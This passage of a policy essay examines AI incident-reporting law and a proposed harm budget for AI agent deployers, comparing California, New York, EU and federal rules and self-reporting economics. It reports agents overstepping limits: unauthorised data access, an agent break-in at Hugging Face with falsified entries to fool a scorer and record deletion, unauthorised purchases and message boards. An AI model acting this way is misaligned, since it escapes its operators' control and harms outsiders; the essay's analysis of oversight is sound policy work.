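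Another case became public two weeks later. Curi and Isenstadt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* that Claude had obtained data from the state on its own initiative. Anthropic said the data were totals derived from voter records, and Georgia said nobody had accessed its voter registration system. Anthropic had already informed the state and the White House. This time, federal officials wanted the affected party, Georgia, to disclose the incident sooner, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Officials Urged Georgia to Disclose Claude Data Query Sooner, Axios Reports* (2026).

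Regulators often treat complaints from victims as a check on companies' reports, but some victims would rather say nothing. Georgia was about to hold an election, and news of a problem with voter data could have alarmed people more than the incident warranted. A bank or hospital might also worry about alarming its customers or patients.

### The wiki episode that OpenAI hadn't disclosed

In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

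The researchers could do this without OpenAI's logs because a wiki keeps a public record of changes and the site was so quiet that 17,000 posts stood out. On a busy forum, the same posts could have passed for ordinary traffic. Most places where agents act, such as shops' order systems and private email accounts, have no public edit history.

The harm is hard to price. Nobody had been using the wiki much, so the cost was probably some hosting and cleanup. In a budget measured in dollars, the episode might count for only a few hundred, even though OpenAI, regulators and the public all had good reason to know about it.

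OpenAI said it was "past time" to set standards for when and how it shares misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reported that the company promised a framework within weeks and said it was working with dozens of regulators. OpenAI published the framework later in September and disclosed six reports of what it called "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models.

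Anthropic has also promised a regular process for publishing such findings, with criteria for what it reports and when. These commitments improve on deciding case by case, but each company would still define a reportable incident for itself, so the totals wouldn't be comparable. Six reports from OpenAI and four categories from Anthropic don't show which company's agents did more harm, or even which company had more incidents.

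A harm budget would make that discretion more valuable, because each disclosure would use up part of the company's allowance.

### Whether harm done in a test should count

Most of these cases arose in testing or internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, as were the models in Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents. A budget that covered only agents working for customers would not have included any of that harm.

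A company that uses an agent for its own work is that agent's deployer, and the agent can harm outsiders just as a commercial service can. In March, for example, an internal agent at Meta exposed user data.

A better argument for leaving out tests is that counting every test failure against the budget would give companies a reason to test less, or more gently. Developers run tests to find bad behaviour before it reaches customers, and often switch off safeguards to see what a model can do. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its cybersecurity incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack and more safeguards are running.

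Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and its costs didn't depend on what the agents were for. An exemption for tests would also be easy to abuse, since a company could describe an early commercial release as an evaluation. NHTSA's crash-reporting rules suggest a better boundary. They cover crashes on public roads, whatever the reason for the trip, but not crashes on a company's own track. A harm budget could likewise ignore anything that stays inside a test environment and count any harm that reaches an outsider. Companies would then have a financial reason to isolate their tests properly.

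After the October cases, Anthropic restricted its models' access to the live internet during evaluations. This protects outsiders, but it also makes the tests less realistic and easier for models to recognise. Developers could reduce this problem by testing on real websites whose owners have consented and would be compensated for any damage.

The large share of test cases may also reflect where the companies looked more than where harm occurs. Anthropic's widest search mainly covered records from its own testing and training, which it was free to keep and read. Companies have less freedom with customers' records. Anthropic discovered the January incident in August. Under the 30-day retention default it had in 2025, a customer's log from the day of the incident would have been deleted about six months earlier.

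## Which agent incidents the law requires companies to report

Several jurisdictions already had incident-reporting rules in July 2026. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara, the public still learned about that summer's break-ins from AI companies, breached firms, independent researchers and government evaluators rather than through those rules. Most of the rules apply only after deaths, injuries or very large losses, so a company may not have to report alarming behavior by its agents to anyone.

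### State and EU rules compared

California's governor approved SB 53 in September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and another for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The EU presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk.

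| | California | New York | EU, high-risk systems | EU, largest general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | In practice, from December 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers; deployers must alert them and the authorities | Providers |
| What counts | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents | Serious incidents |
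| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" |
| Who follows up | Office of Emergency Services reviews reports; attorney general sues | Office in the Department of Financial Services makes rules; attorney general sues | Provider investigates; national regulators can intervene | AI Office can demand documents and test the model |
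| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Administrative fines | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What officials publish | Anonymised annual summary | Annual report from 2028 | No routine publication of reports | No routine publication of reports |

Fines under SB 53, California's AI law, apply only to large frontier developers, which are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that these companies must also send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. SB 53 doesn't expressly allow the Office of Emergency Services to inspect a company's logs, so officials who doubt a report have little to check it against.

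CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain the incident reports through a records request, and that the governor and legislators may receive redacted versions. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will be anonymous, so nobody could use it to work out how much harm a particular company had caused.

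New York replaced its law's original text before the law took effect but kept the 72-hour reporting deadline. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call this shorter deadline a marked departure from California's. In the version the governor first signed, the 72 hours began when the developer determined that an incident had occurred, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. A company could therefore spend three weeks deciding what had happened and still report on time. Individuals can't sue under the law, but the Department of Financial Services can pass reports to the attorney general, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that New York's penalties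 for repeat violations are higher than California's.

SB 53 has inspired a similar framework in Illinois too, according to Ziosi and colleagues in the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems. It probably has little practical effect yet, because the 2026 amendments postponed the rules it depends on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the same amendments added Article 75(1a), which applies the deadlines and fines to general-purpose AI systems. The survey excludes the US and China. Of its 105 entries on serious-incident reporting, 78 record that no rule exists. Britain and Australia each have more than 40 provisions on general-purpose AI but only two on reporting incidents.

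### What makes an incident serious enough

A critical safety incident in California is any of four things:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

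California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that New York's legislators considered a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but adopted California's definition. SB 53's deception clause is the only one that can apply before anyone is harmed.

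The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's. It covers death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that wiped a company's customer database might qualify in the EU even if the damage was far below California's $1 billion threshold, but an unauthorised $300 purchase would not qualify under either definition.

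### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the break-in didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Most of the definition doesn't seem to apply, because the attack isn't known to have killed or injured anyone and nothing suggests that it cost Hugging Face anything like $1 billion. The deception clause is the only part that might apply.

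Whether the clause on deception applies is harder to decide. Some of the agents made false entries to mislead the software scoring them, and some tried to delete or alter records. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it designed the test to elicit this behavior, because the test measured hacking. But the deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. An official could reasonably decide that agents trying to raise a test score didn't make mass death or a billion-dollar loss more likely. Another could reply that some 700 agents cooperated to attack a company without permission, which closely resembles the early stage of the loss of control that the law is meant to catch.

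SB 53's reporting threshold has no numerical test for whether a developer must report an incident. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) warns that thresholds like this are hard to apply under time pressure. The developer is also the first to apply the threshold, since officials see a report only if the developer decides to file one.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho's outlet, Mission Local, that settling for the narrower law was a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in ways its user hadn't requested. The break-in would have been more likely to qualify under that definition, although SB 1047 also required that an incident demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm.

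New York's law would probably have led to the same result as California's, because it uses the same definition. Its 72-hour reporting deadline applies only to incidents that meet that definition.

OpenAI notified the authorities in the EU. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue in Lawfare, an online legal publication, that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the break-in but may not require companies to report future incidents. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to models that a company has placed on the EU market, and the Act largely exempts earlier research and testing. Most of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, but some were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. If OpenAI had run the same test with only the research model, it would have had a stronger argument for not reporting the break-in.

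Whether a company must report an incident also depends on the outcome. If Hugging Face had blocked every attempt to get in, there might have been no serious harm to property and no breach of anyone's rights. The agents' behaviour would have been just as worrying, but whether a regulator heard about it would have depended on how good the victim's security was.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific than the Act. It sets a five-day deadline for a first report, counted from when a company learns that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. A company that discovered a break-in on 12 July and accepted that it was reportable under all three sets of rules would have until 15 July to report it in New York, 17 July under the EU code and 27 July in California.

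Even if a company reports an incident promptly, outsiders may not investigate it. GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require an outside investigation, or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

### What US federal law requires

No US federal law requires AI companies in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes older laws that cover some of the consequences. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice to people whose personal data a breach has exposed. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads the public about the safety of its products.

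These laws would cover some agent incidents. If an agent leaked medical records, the company holding them would probably have to notify the patients. But unauthorised headphone purchases expose no data, and at $438,000 a year they would be immaterial to a large public company's investors. Merken and Scarcella say a developer may have no clear duty to tell the public about alarming behaviour it finds in a test if nobody outside the company is harmed.

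Another law, which Congress passed in 2022, will eventually cover part of the gap. It tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. Infosecurity Magazine reported that operators were still waiting for the final rules in September 2026 (Poireault, 2026). Under such rules, a water company attacked by an agent would report the incident as its victim, perhaps without knowing that an agent was responsible.

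Congress has also been considering a bill that would require AI companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. It would address the problem more directly than any existing federal reporting duty because companies would have to report such behaviour even if it caused no damage.

### Control incidents and control near misses

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA also defines incidents by what the agent did. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and those actions compromise limits that its operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or maintain human oversight. This can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if no outsider is affected. The Hugging Face break-in was plainly a control incident by this definition.

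A control near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. An event that narrowly avoids causing harm can still be a control incident. If the card issuer had declined the $300 payment, the customer would have lost nothing, but the shopping agent would still have overstepped her instructions. A record of harm would count the attempt only as a near miss, but it could be a control incident if it were significant enough. A control near miss might occur if the deployer accidentally switched off payment approval for a week but no agent made an unauthorized payment during that time.

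The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which an information system is the target. One event can be both, as happened at Hugging Face. An unauthorised payment might be only a control incident.

The agencies exclude actions that an attacker directed through hidden text or a backdoor deliberately trained into the model. This makes sense if the aim is to learn when agents exceed their limits on their own, since companies already have procedures for handling attacks. But a company has to find out why the agent acted before it can classify the event, and the evidence may be gone. A harm budget with the same exclusion would miss real losses, because a customer whose agent obeyed a hidden instruction is also $300 worse off.

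Even the agencies' descriptions of control incidents differ slightly. In its press release, the NSA (2026) describes them as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent, whereas the guidance refers to limits set by the operator and doesn't require an effect on any external party. The unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's models set up before July could fit the guidance's definition, but a company relying on the press release might decide that they had no real-world impact. If reporting became compulsory, companies would need a single definition.

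The guidance contains ten practices, from preparation to reporting. Companies should collect, keep and analyse evidence, coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. They should also set criteria for scoring incident severity, although the agencies list severity scores among their areas for future work. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that the agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

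These practices are voluntary, though the NSA "strongly" encourages organisations to adopt them. Nobody knows how many notices full compliance would produce. According to CyberScoop, many researchers at the leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer.

NIST is still working out who should do what after an incident. It held a workshop with more than 400 participants in May, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists three topics for future work: evidence collection, information sharing, and how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users.

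### The White House demand

The White House has been more forceful, but without new legal authority. In October, the leaders of its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies not to expect tolerance for late notification or inadequate corrective action. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force then held its first official meeting and discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems.

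The demand builds on the September accord between the White House and AI companies, which President Trump has called "morally binding". No statute or regulation appears to support the demand, although some news reports described it as a mandate. The task force has until 12 February 2027, 120 days after its 15 October meeting, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

A demand like this can still work on a few large companies that want government contracts and good relations with officials. Anthropic told the White House about the Georgia voter data before the case became public. The White House probably doesn't know about the headphones deployer, which hasn't signed the accord.

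### GovAI's proposals

GovAI recommends seven changes to the state and EU rules. Each one bears on a problem that the incidents of 2026 exposed:

| Recommendation | A case from 2026 that shows the need |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | OpenAI's models had set up unauthorised message boards for at least two months before the break-in |
| Include training, testing and internal use | Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during tests |
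| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR could investigate only what OpenAI allowed it to |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Police had no way to tell that a false tip came from an AI model |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Some transcripts of the Hugging Face attack had gaps |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI acknowledged the wiki episode only after outsiders published it |
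| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out and share the lessons | A Claude model submitted 19 more visa applications after its first |

The proposals on independent investigation, attribution and preserved data would help a harm budget most, because a regulator needs all three to check a company's account. Near-miss reports would be useful warnings but wouldn't belong in the harm total. But GovAI's brief concerns developers of the most advanced models, so its recommendations would have little effect on a shopping service that uses someone else's model.

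### The case for covering more than frontier developers

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a broader proposal from the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argues that rules based on training computation can't account for agents, and that an agent's autonomy, tools and setting are better guides to risk. If the headphones deployer used a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold in California's law, its agents could still charge just as many cards.

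By early 2026, companies and individuals had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools. About half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Meta's Muse, an agent system released in September, quickly passed four million users. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download and run on their own computers could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

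A developer that has published a model's weights can't see what people do with the model. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to extend along the supply chain, from the developer to the companies that deploy the model. They also want common standards for reporting and analysing incidents, cheaper ways to file reports, and strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. They warn that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this problem.

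Their criteria suit a harm budget much better than a computation threshold does, but they are harder to apply. A developer can calculate training computation, whereas autonomy is a matter of judgement and a deployer can change it quickly by altering a setting. A regulator could start with a simpler rule, such as covering any commercial deployer whose agents can make payments, delete data or publish material. This would still leave out people running agents on their own computers, and some small businesses would need an exemption or a very short form.

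### Burden, over-reporting and security

Companies already complain about duplicate reports. A cyber incident at one utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. Similarly, if an agent leaked patients' records, the hospital might have to notify an EU data regulator within 72 hours and American patients within 60 days, and a publicly traded hospital company might also have to file a disclosure for investors. Another report on the agent would take staff away from containing the leak.

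California partly avoids duplicate reports by allowing its Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal reporting standard as sufficient. A developer that meets that standard doesn't have to report the incident again to the state. The EU and the US could similarly agree on a core reporting form, but they would first have to agree on what an incident is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that none of the regulations it compares defines the general term "incident".

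Broad rules can also lead companies to send officials too many trivial reports. If a company faces a fine for omitting an incident but no penalty for reporting a trivial one, its lawyers will tend to report everything, and a dangerous case could go unread among thousands of failed logins. NHTSA raised its threshold for minor crashes in 2025, partly because it had received many trivial reports. This problem is a good reason to rank incidents by severity and ask for less detail on the minor ones, but a weaker reason to ignore them altogether.

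The hardest objection to answer is that incident reports could help attackers. A useful report on a break-in might describe a flaw that other companies haven't fixed, and a government database of such reports would attract spies and criminals. SB 53 requires officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before passing reports on, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. But if reports stay secret, victims and researchers can't correct them. Officials could publish a short notice immediately and the technical details once companies have fixed the flaw.

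All three problems would be less severe with a harm budget. The headphones deployer could report 1,460 unauthorised purchases and $438,000 of losses in a single annual return, much as a power plant reports its yearly carbon dioxide emissions. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the total, and an auditor could inspect the underlying records privately.

### Why these reports don't add up to a total

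Under these laws, companies assess incidents one at a time when deciding whether to report. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* identifies this as a reason regulators may miss harm that accumulates. For the headphones deployer, it would take about 3.3 million unauthorised purchases at $300 each to cause $1 billion of losses, or nearly 2,300 years at the present rate. Even then, the losses wouldn't meet California's threshold, because they wouldn't come from a single incident.

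If 2,300 deployers had the same record, their customers would lose about $1 billion a year. None would have to report any purchase as a critical safety incident in California or New York, or as a serious incident in the EU.

A developer that files nothing under SB 53 may have had no incidents, many small ones, or a severe one that it failed to notice. A power plant in the EU system has to submit a verified emissions figure every year, however low. A harm budget would likewise require every deployer covered by the cap to file at fixed intervals, reporting the number of tasks its agents ran and the harm it found, including losses too small to report individually. A deployer that reported no harm would have to show how it had looked for it.

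## Why a company would report harm that counts against it

If a deployer finds 1,460 unauthorised purchases in its logs, it can report them or keep quiet. Under a harm budget, an honest report would cost it money and use up part of its cap. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991; final version 1994) sets out the standard economic model of this choice.

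### When confessing is cheaper than hiding

In the model, a regulator examines a random share *p* of companies, and any company it catches pays a penalty *s*. A company that confesses pays *r* instead and avoids the examination. It confesses if:

*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

Kaplow and Shavell find that the regulator should set *r* equal to *p* × *s*. If it asks for more, no company confesses, and if it asks for less, causing harm becomes cheaper and more companies will do it. At *p* × *s*, companies have as much reason to avoid harm as they would without the option to confess, and the regulator saves money because it needn't examine those that confess.

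Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies have caused harm, an examination costs $50,000 and the regulator examines 20% of companies. Without confessions, it carries out 200 examinations for $10 million. If the 300 confess, it examines 20% of the other 700, or 140 companies, for $7 million. It can't skip these examinations, even though all 700 companies are innocent, because the 300 wouldn't confess without the risk of being examined.

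### What the budget adds

Suppose the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering a company's hidden harm and would then impose a $10 million penalty. Hiding the harm costs the company $2 million on average. Reporting it brings a $1 million fine and uses up budget worth $3 million to the company, so the company hides the harm. Without the budget, reporting would cost only the $1 million fine, and the company would report the harm.

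The chance of discovery has to exceed 40% before reporting is cheaper. If auditors find the harm at only 80% of the companies that are hiding some, the regulator has to audit more than half of all companies. Other changes can have the same effect:

| Change | Average cost of hiding | Cost of reporting | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $4 million | Hide |
| Discovery rises to 45% | $4.5 million | $4 million | Report |
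| Penalty for hiding rises to $25 million | $5 million | $4 million | Report |
| Regulator waives the fine for reporting | $2 million | $3 million | Hide |
| Regulator waives the fine and counts reported harm at half weight | $2 million | $1.5 million | Report |

Raising the penalty is the cheapest change for the regulator, but a company can't pay more than it has. If a small deployer is worth $5 million, a $25 million penalty deters it no more than a $5 million one, and the chance of discovery would have to exceed 80% to make reporting worthwhile. Counting reported harm at half weight avoids this problem but loosens the cap. The regulator would have to publish the full total separately so that nobody mistook the discount for an improvement in safety.

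The $3 million also depends on how close the company is to its cap. If it has only a one in ten chance of reaching the cap that year, the lost room is worth $300,000 on average. Reporting then costs $1.3 million, which is less than hiding the harm would cost, so the company reports it. Once the chance exceeds one in three, hiding is cheaper. Companies therefore have the strongest reason to hide harm when close to the cap, which is when the regulator most needs accurate figures.

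A company can hide a single harm, such as a leak of medical records that nobody has noticed, more easily than many small ones, because each additional harm raises the chance of discovery. Suppose each hidden purchase has a one in a thousand chance of reaching the regulator through a complaint, and one complaint triggers a full recount. The chance of discovery passes 40% by the 511th purchase and is about 77% with 1,460 purchases.

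Kaplow and Shavell also work out whom to examine when companies can confess to harms of different sizes. If *R* is the highest cost that any reporter pays and *S* is the most that a liar can pay in total, the chance of examining a company that reports harm costing it *r* should be:

(*R* − *r*) ÷ (*S* − *r*)

With *R* at $4 million and *S* at $10 million, the regulator should examine 40% of companies that report nothing, 25% of those whose report costs them $2 million, and none of those that pay the full $4 million. In practice, the regulator should also check some of the last group, since a company could admit to one large harm and conceal another. But companies that report no harm still deserve the most scrutiny, even though many inspectors would instinctively start with those that report the most.

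Regulators can rarely set penalties this precisely. *Penalizing Lies and Optimal Monitoring* (2019) finds that self-reports can still improve behaviour when some companies lie, as long as the regulator punishes the lies it detects.

### Lawsuits, reputation and the incentive not to look

Reporting harm often exposes a company to consequences worse than a fine. A candid report describes what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that these details are as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

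If lawsuits and lost customers would cost the company in the example another $3 million whenever the harm became public, reporting would cost $7 million for certain, while hiding the harm would bring a 20% chance of paying $13 million. The company would then report only if the chance of discovery exceeded 54%. Customers and courts could lower that threshold by treating concealment more harshly than the original harm. If concealment raised the losses from lawsuits and customers from $3 million to $7.5 million, the threshold would return to 40%. The added penalty was probably far larger for Cruise, which lost its driverless permits after giving incomplete accounts of a crash.

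Companies have been slow to report incidents they knew about. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. OpenAI later said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. An unfinished investigation is a plausible reason for the delay, but it would no longer be an excuse if companies could send a short first notice and a fuller report later.

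A company that never looks for harm has nothing to report. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that some people don't report because they don't know what they have done. In the budget example, suppose the regulator treats harm that a company didn't know about as if the company had reported it, so discovery costs the company $4 million instead of $10 million. With a 20% chance of discovery, not knowing about the harm costs $800,000 on average, compared with $2 million for hiding it and $4 million for reporting it. The company also saves the cost of monitoring.

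More audits won't make companies look for harm. At a 50% chance of discovery, hiding a known harm costs a company $5 million on average and reporting it costs $4 million, so the company reports it. But not knowing about the harm costs only $2 million, so the company is better off not looking. To change that, the regulator has to apply the full $10 million penalty to any harm that a reasonable search would have found. Companies would then have to search, and some would spend more on searching than the regulator saved on audits, an objection Kaplow and Shavell raise themselves.

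Leniency for prompt reporting can't replace a duty to search for harm. According to Hoefer, Anthropic didn't detect the false police tip in Philadelphia until late September. A promise of leniency would therefore have done little to shorten the delay.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines.

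The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report near misses, but few did, because they didn't trust the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA took over as a neutral recipient, and it still runs the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA pays most of the cost but doesn't see who sent the reports.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all use the system. A report goes through these steps:

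1. The reporter describes the event and fills in a strip with a name and contact details.
2. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and may call the reporter to clarify it.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and sends it back, which gives the reporter proof of filing.
4. Staff remove names and generalise dates, times and other details that could identify someone before they add the report to a public database.

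In return, the FAA promises not to fine the reporter or suspend their licence, even if it learns of the violation in another way. It can still record that a violation took place. The promise applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the reporter filed within ten days of committing it or becoming aware of it, and the FAA hasn't found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years. Accidents, crimes and cases that reveal a lack of competence don't qualify. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

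The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total. NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity.

NASA also warns against using the reports to estimate how common a problem is. If 700 pilots report flying at the wrong altitude, at least 700 such events probably took place, but the true number could be far higher. Pilots differ in whether they know about the system and want to use it, and nobody routinely verifies their accounts. The immunity probably also skews which events are reported, because a pilot has more reason to file after a mistake that air traffic control has noticed. The immunity covers individuals, whereas a harm budget would penalise companies. An engineer at the headphones deployer has no licence to lose and may fear the employer more than the regulator. Under a separate FAA scheme, an airline can avoid a fine if it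 discloses a violation before the agency discovers it and then fixes the cause.

### Whether companies that confess also improve

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered companies a similar bargain since 1995. If a company finds a violation through a systematic audit, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it and prevents a repeat, the agency waives the punitive part of the fine. If the company found the violation some other way, the agency reduces that part by only 75%, which gives companies a reason to audit themselves. The EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rules, and the offer excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

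Toffel and Short found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) that facilities that disclosed violations later complied better with regulations and had fewer accidental releases of pollution than comparable facilities. Regulators also inspected them less often, which Toffel and Short think the improvement justified. The evidence can't fully separate the effect of disclosure from the kind of company that chooses to disclose. For example, a manager who had already decided to clean up a plant might start by reporting its old violations.

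Other research suggests that leniency works best alongside frequent inspections. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel found that companies were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves where regulators watched them closely, and less likely if they had poor records.

The violations that companies disclosed were also mostly small. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that many concerned missing reports and records, and that they were typically less serious than those the EPA found itself. A company could therefore admit to a paperwork error and be inspected less often while a larger problem went undetected. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, only companies that pay heavily for what they admit can expect less scrutiny. A regulator would have little reason to trust a deployer more because it had reported ten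 unauthorised purchases.

### What happens when companies reward low counts

US employers must keep a log of workplace injuries, and many reward managers or teams for keeping the number low, some with a bonus or prize for each month without an injury. An employee who reports a sprained wrist may lose the prize for all of their colleagues. A harm budget would create the same pressure not to report within a deployer if managers' bonuses depended on staying under the cap.

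Employers record too few injuries. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared medical claims at 38 construction contractors with the injury logs those contractors kept for the regulator. Contractors with a good safety climate had left out 47% of the injuries that belonged in the logs, while those with a poor safety climate had left out 81%. A regulator that relied on the logs would have underestimated the difference between good and bad contractors, and might have ranked some of them in the wrong order.

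It is less clear that rewards for low injury counts cause under-reporting. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the research in 2012 and found only two studies of how incentive schemes affected injury reporting, neither of which found a relationship. Many of the experts it consulted still thought such rewards could discourage reports. In an earlier survey by the same office, more than half of occupational health practitioners said companies had pressed them to play down injuries. The effect is plausible enough that a regulator shouldn't wait for better studies. It could forbid deployers from tying pay to recorded harm but let them reward staff for finding problems.

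### Employees who report their employers

Employees can also expose hidden harm, as auditors and customers can. Suppose ten employees know about it, and each has a 3% chance of telling the regulator. In the budget example, this raises the chance of discovery from 20% to about 41%, just enough to make reporting the cheaper choice. At a start-up where two people know, the chance rises to only about 25%. The chance would also be lower at a company that left other agents to monitor its agents, since fewer people would know about the harm.

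Employees play an important role in detecting fraud in other industries. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% outside health care.

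Whistleblowers can also expose a regulator that has become too lenient. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines used the FAA's disclosure scheme to report that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It kept flying the aircraft for more than a week, with the approval of an FAA supervisor. Two FAA inspectors objected and eventually took their complaint to Congress. The FAA then proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. Without those inspectors, the safe harbour would have protected Southwest even though the airline hadn't met the scheme's conditions.

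Before May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and they could lose equity if they refused. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, and forbids the developers from stopping them. But it wouldn't protect an engineer who reported the headphones deployer, because the deployer isn't a frontier developer and $300 purchases aren't a catastrophic risk. General employment law might help if a harm budget made it illegal to hide the purchases, but paying the engineer a share of the penalty would probably help more.

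### The White House offer of liability relief

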